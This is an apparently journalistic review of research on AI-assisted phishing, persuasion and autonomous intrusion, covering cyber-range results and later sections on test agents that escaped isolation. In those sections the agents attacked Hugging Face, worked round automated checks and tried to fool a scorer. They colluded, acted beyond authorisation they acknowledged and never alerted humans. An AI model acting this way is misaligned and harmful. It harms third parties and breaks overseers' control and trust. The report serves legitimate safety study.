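In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) separately tested three steps of an attack: collecting personal data, impersonating someone and writing phishing emails. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, as available in July 2024, with and without web access.

For the data collection, the researchers gave the models the names of ten leading universities and asked for details of the computer science professors there. The Claude agent, which could search the web and follow links, found 612 professors and the email addresses of 94.6 per cent of them. The GPT agent found 570 professors and 95.9 per cent of their addresses. Without web access, Claude listed 1,384 names, of which only 795 were correct. Gemini refused the task. An attacker might do slightly worse than these figures suggest, because the team made five attempts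 at each person's contact details and counted a success if any was correct.

The impersonation test involved social media posts in the name of 50 professors. Three language models, voting by majority, judged up to 93.9 per cent of the posts authentic. Human reviewers agreed with the models more than 90 per cent of the time on a sample. The test included no genuine posts for comparison, so a judge that accepted anything plausible would also have scored well. The 93.9 per cent figure was for a post recommending AI research, which a computer science professor might well write. When the post claimed that language models are highly secure against misuse, the best result was 73.5 per cent.

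In the phishing test, Kim and colleagues showed 60 people from 25 organisations seven emails each in an online survey and asked what they would do on receiving them. For the most successful version, 28 of the 60 (46.67 per cent) said they would click on the link. The researchers' summary describes this figure as an increase in the click rate, but they never sent anyone a phishing email. The participants knew that AI had written the emails for a study, and what people say in a survey may differ a good deal from what they do with real emails. The figure is also the highest of seven results, so it is probably partly due to luck.

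Comparisons within the survey are more useful, because the same people judged every version. GPT's emails got twice as many intended clicks when it had web access. Claude's emails did best when the sender belonged to a different organisation from the recipient. The researchers think people were less able to spot a false address from an organisation they didn't know. In about 13 per cent of the answers about emails written with web access, people doubted the email but intended to click anyway, so teaching people to be suspicious may not be enough.

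### What a click costs and what it is worth

All three teams put the cost of a personalised email at about 3 to 4 cents, though they used different models. Their estimates of human effort differ much more. Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes per person to match their tool's research and writing by hand, while the researcher in Braunschweig took seven minutes and still got the highest click rate in that study.

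Dividing cost by click rate gives about 29 cents per click for the AI emails in Braunschweig. Seven minutes of human time costs about $4 at the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues use, which comes to nearly $17 per click, and at their global average wage it is about $1.10. The software was therefore cheaper per click even though its emails were less than half as effective. But an attacker who needs one particular person, such as the head of a payments department, would have done better with a human writer, because the higher chance of success matters more than the price.

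The profit model from the volunteer study also gives different results at the Braunschweig click rate of 10 per cent. The model assumes that 2.35 per cent of clicks bring in $136 each, so an email would earn about 32 cents, less than the 63 cents it costs an attacker on American wages. An attacker on global wages would still make a profit, but would need about 69,000 targets to recover the cost of building the tool, up from about 9,900.

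None of the experiments measured what happened after the click, and even a stolen password may be useless if the account also requires a code from the victim's phone. The click rates also leave out the effect of spam filters. The university in Braunschweig exempted the team's server from its filter so that the emails would arrive. Heiding and colleagues had no such exemption, but when filters blocked some of the spam messages planned for the control group, the researchers used milder ones instead. In a real campaign, the share of targets who click would be the click rate multiplied by the share of emails that get through. The share that gets through may be high at first, since the Braunschweig filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the team tested it. But Czybik and colleagues point out that defenders could have blocked the rest once they noticed the repeated sender names.

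The models in all these experiments are about two years old. Newer ones would probably write better emails, but recipients change too. Earlier exercises at Braunschweig in 2024 had click rates of 5.3 and 7.0 per cent, while a similar message in the later experiment had a rate of 4.1 per cent. The researchers suggest that staff had become more careful, though they note holidays and unused accounts could also explain the drop.

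### Phone calls

Voice phishing, or vishing, is phishing by telephone. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes ViKing, a system that makes such calls without a human. One program turns the victim's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. The paper reports that, in an experiment with 240 participants, ViKing persuaded many to reveal sensitive information, including some who had received an explicit warning about such calls.

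A phone scam also involves practical work during or after the call, such as logging in to the victim's bank account and moving the money. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) found that AI agents could carry out these steps for common phone scams and tried again when the victim gave them wrong information. It did not test whether the agents could convince anyone to cooperate. Together, the two 2024 papers show that AI can do each half of the job under test conditions, but not how often a whole scam would succeed against people who were not expecting a call.

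### Long conversations

Many frauds depend on the victim coming to trust a stranger over a long exchange of messages. The largest body of evidence on how persuasive AI is in conversation concerns politics and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. The models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were much newer than those in the phishing studies.

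In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

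The AI systems moved people's ratings about 13 or 14 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The debaters moved them 8.3 points, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm 6.9 and the online workers 4.7. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters another eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. That raised their effect to 9.7 points, still about 4 points below the AI systems.

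The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters and made only about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

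In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers report that the AI was more than three times as effective, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of about 15 pence is more reliable, with a plausible range of 11 to 18 pence.

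Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on political ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' influence was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, the researchers gave people a new chance to donate, and neither the AI's conversations nor the canvassers' made a detectable difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues name scams as a concern but did not test them, so any conclusion about fraud is an inference. Two of their results seem likely to apply to scams. The persuasive effect fades within months, but this matters little to a fraudster, who often needs only one payment. False claims also worked about as well as true ones, which helps a fraudster, who has to lie.

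Persuasion was also far easier in the experiments than in real fraud for other reasons. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid for it, whereas most people ignore a message from a stranger. They were giving part of a £1 bonus to a well-known charity, which takes much less persuasion than sending their savings to an unknown account. No bank or relative had a chance to step in.

The medium also matters, because the AI gained an advantage from long, instant replies. It would lose much of that advantage in a phishing email, which is a single short message, or a phone call, which can go no faster than people speak. It might then do no better than a skilled human, but most criminal gangs would still gain because they can't hire champion debaters. An investment scam run through a chat app is closer to the conditions in which the AI did best, but the fraudster has to keep the victim's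 trust for weeks, and the conversations in these experiments typically lasted less than 15 minutes.

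## Tests of intrusion skill, in exercises and on live networks

The phishing experiments ended when the target clicked, so they didn't test what an agent can do inside a computer system. Researchers test this by having agents try to break into a single flawed program, a practice network or, with the owner's permission, a real network. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises. By December 2026 two models had broken into the hardest practice network of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on every completed attempt, although no human was defending it.

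### Isolated tasks and time horizons

Early tests mostly involved one flaw at a time. In a capture-the-flag task, a format from hacking competitions, testers hide a short piece of text (the flag) in a vulnerable system, and the agent has to find and exploit the weakness to retrieve it. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) traces the field from single agents running in a simple loop, such as those of Fang and colleagues in 2024, to teams of agents that can attack several machines in a row.

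AISI grades its tasks by the experience a human would need. Apprentice tasks require one to three years of cybersecurity experience, and expert tasks require ten or more. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, when a model first completed an expert task. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of expert tasks.

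Such percentages don't measure how long a task an agent can handle, so AISI also estimates a time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes with a given probability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses a probability of 80 per cent. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It allowed each model 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

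AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the best model at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is growth by a factor of 2.8 in a year. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, or growth by a factor of 5.9 in a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a separate study with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

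At the February rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would take about 23 months to reach eight hours. But less than eight months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt. Part of that jump comes from starting with Sonnet 4.5, which was not the strongest model of its time at hacking. The result also rests on only six tasks, and AISI had timed few people on them. AISI wrote that it could not tell whether the newest models were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, and without the token limit the models succeed so often that no time horizon can be calculated.

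### A 32-step attack on a practice company

A real intruder has to combine many skills over hours or days. To test whether AI agents can do this, AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines on four subnets (sections with limited connections between them). The agent starts with access to the network but no passwords, and its goal is to copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the task.

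*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps in nine milestones. Counting the completed steps shows how far a failed attempt got. The agent has to map the network, steal credentials, move between machines and figure out how an unfamiliar program works without its source code. It runs in a simple loop and has Kali Linux, a version of Linux with security-testing tools. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, and the scaffold condenses the agent's history as it grows.

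Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 in AISI's May results. AISI had first reported 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

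With only ten attempts per version, the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview may be chance. Three successes mean the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 60 per cent, and six mean it could be from 31 to 83 per cent. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, gives better evidence of improvement. The earlier version got stuck in the parts that resemble an ordinary office network and never finished, while the later one finished 3 of 10 attempts. By the chain formula, finishing the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts would mean completing each step, retries included, about 98 per cent of the time.

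The token limit probably made the models look weaker than they are. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have got further with more. But other features of the range made the attack easier. AISI placed the flaws, so a route to the database always existed, whereas an intruder in a real network may spend days looking for a route that doesn't exist. The range had no defenders or defensive software, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" in which the attacker already has a foothold.

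### A harder network with no planted route

AISI then built harder ranges, including one called Zero Energy, which it spent five months building with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The builders did not deliberately include a route to the goal. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, as Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports. AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would complete the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

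Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes its three separately managed parts, one each for ordinary office work, administration and research. Administrators have to use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. AISI told the agent to obtain the main administrator account's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) in the research network, and gave it no further guidance.

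OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate in this setting is very likely above 75 per cent. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed attempts, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

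A misconfigured router complicates the result. AISI had meant the agents to break into machines on the outer edge of the network first, but the router let them reach internal services from the start, though they still had no password. In Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI describes the models as starting from "a position of assumed compromise", so the test measured what they could do after getting in. The error doesn't make the network unrealistic, since real companies also misconfigure routers without noticing, but it is unclear whether the models would have beaten the network as AISI designed it. AISI plans to test a corrected version from both inside and outside.

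The conditions favoured the agents in other ways too. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well with the simulated machines, and the agents' goal was to steal a credential. No security team was watching, and the models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. But it also lacked the careless users and neglected old systems that usually help an intruder.

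The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for the models' skill, since a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results, but it doesn't follow that they would do at least as well against a company with human defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results neither prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation nor show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and that the newest models could probably break into some British organisations unaided.

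### From the first machine to the rest

Researchers can't tell from a few hand-built ranges which features of a network slow agents down, because the ranges differ in many ways at once. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ranges automatically and in bulk. Their system started with 239 packaged environments, each containing a publicly known flaw. An agent exploited each flaw and recorded what an attacker gains from it, such as the ability to read files or run commands. The system then linked flaws when one gave an attacker what the next required. A flaw that only lets an attacker read files, for example, can't lead to one that requires running commands. Finally, an agent with exploit instructions attacked each network, and the researchers kept only the networks where it reached the end.

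Of 1,840 candidates, 1,148 passed. They contain 287 attack routes, each set in networks of four sizes. Every route has three vulnerable machines, and the agent can reach the second only from the first and the third only from the second. The researchers then tested four models without the exploit instructions. The last column of the table is the geometric mean of success on the second and third machines, calculated from the published figures.

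| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | First footholds that led to the third machine | Average success at each later machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% | 73% |

Between 24.5 and 47.0 per cent of the runs that compromised the first machine failed to finish, which Jiang and colleagues call a sustained-compromise gap. Every model did better on each later machine than on the first, so the gap came from failures adding up across machines rather than from the later machines being individually harder. This comparison makes the later machines look somewhat easier than they were, because runs that got past the first machine were more likely to be on an easy route, and runs in which the model refused the task had already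 dropped out.

The agents in the table also had a lot of help, because the researchers told them which services to attack, which known flaw each one had and any credentials they needed. Kimi-K3 finished 55.7 per cent of the networks with this information, 15.4 per cent with only the entry address and the goal, and 20.1 per cent with those and a map of the network. In a larger set of Kimi-K3 runs, about a quarter of the attacks that gained a foothold got no further than the first or second machine when the agent had full information, and about two thirds when it had the minimum. An attacker in an unfamiliar network usually has closer to the minimum.

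Network size mattered less: going from about 7 visible machines to about 50 lowered success by around 10 percentage points. The agents did need 51 to 74 per cent more tool calls, because they examined irrelevant machines. They faced no penalty for the extra noise in these ranges, but each run had a one-hour limit, whereas a typical successful run on Zero Energy lasted at least 15 times that long. In the largest networks, two of the models typically used about the full hour, so some of their failures may have come from running out of time.

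The researchers' selection method probably made the set of networks easier than average. They kept only networks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could complete with instructions. When Kimi-K3 retried 150 of the rejected networks, it completed 12. Every network in the selected set had a route that worked, as in The Last Ones.

### Where agents get stuck

In the Canadian study of planner and worker agents in a practice network, Lohrasbi and colleagues found that attacks tended to stall when agents had to obtain credentials or move to another machine. In the harder of the two scenarios, even agents that followed a human expert's ten-step plan never reached the last three steps. Mamun and colleagues list reading the protected file as step eight of that scenario, so those agents never reached their goal. In the easier scenario, an unattended agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 collected credentials but failed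 to use them.

The agents seldom changed their approach after a failure. In the easier scenario, 20 of 20 reviews by other AI models found no meaningful adaptation when the agents worked entirely on their own, compared with 5 of 20 when they had an expert's plan. In the harder scenario, all 20 reviews found none even with an expert's plan. In most cases the reviewers also attributed part of the agents' difficulties to the scaffold, so the same models might have got further with a better one.

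Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested two open-source agents, Cochise and OpenHands, on a 46-machine network that the Singapore Armed Forces used in a large cyber defence exercise. They ran each agent three times, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both agents mapped the network well. OpenHands got into one machine in every run but never reached a second, and Cochise got into none.

The researchers compared the agents' choices with what they would expect of a skilled human, relying on their own experience rather than on tests of people attacking the same network. Cochise ruled out a possible flaw because the version number didn't match, when an expert would have tried it anyway. It also stayed with an unpromising web server instead of looking at other machines. OpenHands lost its connection to the compromised machine eight times across its runs, and each time it broke in again and went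 on exploring without first stabilising the connection. Technical faults ended the runs after 2 to 5.5 hours, so the agents might have gone further with more time.

The agents in these two studies ran mostly on models from late 2025. A year later, the models that solved Zero Energy designed experiments to test their guesses, which the earlier agents had failed to do. The best models therefore probably no longer have some of the weaknesses seen in these studies, though an attacker using an older or cheaper model would still run into them.

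### How far open-weight models lag

Attackers can avoid a developer's supervision by using open-weight models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them with earlier closed models. It concluded that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 isolated tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The upper figure comes from AISI's cyber ranges. On one of them, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the isolated tasks, but on the range it didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI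 treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. GLM-5.2 also did better than DeepSeek V4-Pro on RangeFactory's larger set of ranges, but that study included no older closed models, so it can't confirm the size of the lag.

Lower prices can make the lag matter less. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs won't help if they all stall at the same step.

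AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026 onwards. If the 4-to-7-month lag held, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, would appear between about mid-March and mid-June 2027. The NCSC's Haigh expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027, according to Diario TI. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads it can often undo that training. Refusals also barely hindered AISI's tests.

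### Agents and professionals on a university network

Practice networks contain only the flaws that their builders put in or overlooked. To test agents on a live network, Lin and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, got permission to attack the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets. The university scanned the machines for known flaws every month, patched them on strict schedules and required firewalls.

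The researchers hired ten professional penetration testers for $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also tested six existing agents and ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor keeps notes and a task list and assigns jobs to sub-agents, up to eight of which ran at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. ARTEMIS works in sessions so that it can summarise its progress, clear the context window and continue. The team ran one version entirely on GPT-5 and another that alternated between several models as supervisor and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

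Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty (*TC*) and severity (*W*), so the total score was S = Σ(TC + W). Severity ran from 1 for a finding of minor interest to 8 for a critical flaw. Technical difficulty was the difficulty of detecting the flaw plus the difficulty of exploiting it. A participant who confirmed a flaw but didn't exploit it lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them all.

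| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

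The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It would also have come second on severity alone, and third on either difficulty or the number of valid findings, so its high rank doesn't depend on the scoring formula. But the team ran each version only once, and a second run could have gone differently.

False positives were the agents' clearest weakness. Of the professionals' 71 findings, 2 were wrong, compared with 7 of the 22 from the two versions of ARTEMIS. A client would have to check every ARTEMIS finding. The agents also had trouble with graphical interfaces.

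The researchers put the cost of certain versions of ARTEMIS at $18 an hour, compared with $60 an hour for a professional. The $18 figure doesn't cover every version and may not apply to the one that placed second. The version that ran only on GPT-5 scored about as well as the middle of the professional group.

The scaffold made a large difference on the real network, where an agent had to keep a long job going. With GPT-5 as the model, ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent, a simpler research scaffold, 19.4. Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours. Of the other agents, Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while mapping the network. The scaffold mattered much less on Cybench, a standard set of capture-the-flag tasks, where GPT-5 solved 48.6 per cent in ARTEMIS and 45.9 per cent in CyAgent, a gap the researchers attributed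 to chance.

This study gives better evidence than any cyber range about how many weaknesses a working network has. All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system. Together they found 49 separate flaws, most of which only one or two people noticed, so even the best missed the majority. The network evidently had several good routes for an attacker, who needs only one.

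The study is weaker evidence on whether an agent could carry out a whole intrusion. Participants had to find and demonstrate flaws, not reach a particular target and steal something from it. Each started with an account that had a student's permissions. They had no reason to avoid detection, since the university had agreed to the test and its IT staff were watching the logs for accidents. The rules forbade destructive actions, and a researcher watched the agents throughout and could stop them. No agent went outside the permitted area, though some have in later tests. The professionals earned a flat fee, so they may have worked less hard than a criminal who stood to profit. The models date from 2025, so the result no longer shows what the best agents can do.

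### New flaws in real software

The best agents can also find zero-days in software that people already use. Irregular, a company outside OpenAI that evaluates AI models, reports one case in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used open-source database system and wrote an exploit that could run code with the database server's permissions. Irregular reproduced the flaw in several release lines, including the latest version at the time.

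The attacker would need network access to the database server. Well-run organisations keep such servers off the internet, so the exploit would be most useful to an intruder who was already inside and wanted to spread. Irregular withheld the technical details while it informed the people responsible for the software, which protects users but keeps other researchers from checking the claim for now. A single discovery can't show how often the model succeeds, or how much searching each success takes.

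OpenAI's standard for Critical, its most dangerous level of cybersecurity skill, is considerably broader. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI has placed both Astra models at this level.

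The database flaw is some evidence that the zero-day condition is met, but it concerns one product, not many. Zero Energy comes closer to testing the condition about new attacks, because the models got only a goal and had to work out their own route. But the faulty router and the lack of defenders make it a weaker test. OpenAI also relied on private benchmarks and expert assessments, which outsiders can't fully examine.

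The software's maintainers can use the same models to look for flaws before attackers do. But once the database's developers publish a patch, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was, then attack servers whose owners haven't installed it.

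## Test agents that reached real systems

The agents and professionals in the university study attacked live machines with the owner's permission. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked organisations and people without their permission and without any human telling them to. These were accidents rather than experiments, but they give some evidence on whether an agent will break into systems or deceive people without being asked.

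### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to retrieve a flag by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them with its usual safety filters off. It intended to keep them off the internet and separate from each other.

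The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They found that many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete with the specified flaw, and these agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. Some escaped the isolated environment through weaknesses in an internal software service. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

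On 10 July, an agent found working logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers disclose internal files and then run the agents' commands. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents ran code on 41 of the server units that process datasets, obtained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from running code on one unit to deep access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

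Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected its own tests to the attack only on 20 July.

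OpenAI could have noticed the problem earlier. Agents had been leaving each other messages in training since May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity that staff traced to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs.

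The intrusion avoids one weakness of the cyber ranges as evidence of skill, because Hugging Face is a working company that built its network for its own purposes. But it doesn't show what a single agent could do for a criminal. Hundreds of agents shared their discoveries, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. METR thinks even a very long-lived agent working alone would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

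The intrusion is also a poor test of stealth. The agents often worked around automated security checks that blocked their next step, but METR found little reasoning about hiding from people. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously while it mapped what it could do. A criminal would have stronger reasons to hide and to do damage.

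### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it.

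METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Most agents evidently had both aims, so the two accounts differ less than they seem to. METR did not have time to review the classifications closely. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to defeat, and they could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

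In their recorded reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board at the time still took part. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did, but they did once. An agent that had gained access to an email account considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the other agents for their consent. One objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access or information), and the agent appears to have dropped the idea. The same group was willing to use stolen logins on a company's servers, so the objection was specific to deceiving a person.

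METR's access was limited. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with METR in advance, and could remove non-public information from METR's text. METR says that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model themselves. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts.

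### California's lawsuit

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told the police about the intrusion before OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

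California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance, which under state law is a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. It seeks court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct and $2,500 for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

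Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK explains that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI had made 27 of these cases public, according to the complaint as described in An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026).

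OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

### Fake identities in AISI's tests

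The main case of agents starting social engineering on their own comes from AISI, less than two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also had the developers' classifiers, the filters that block dangerous uses, switched off to measure the models' full ability. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online.

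In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The table breaks these down by model. The split of the 10 runs is calculated from AISI's totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

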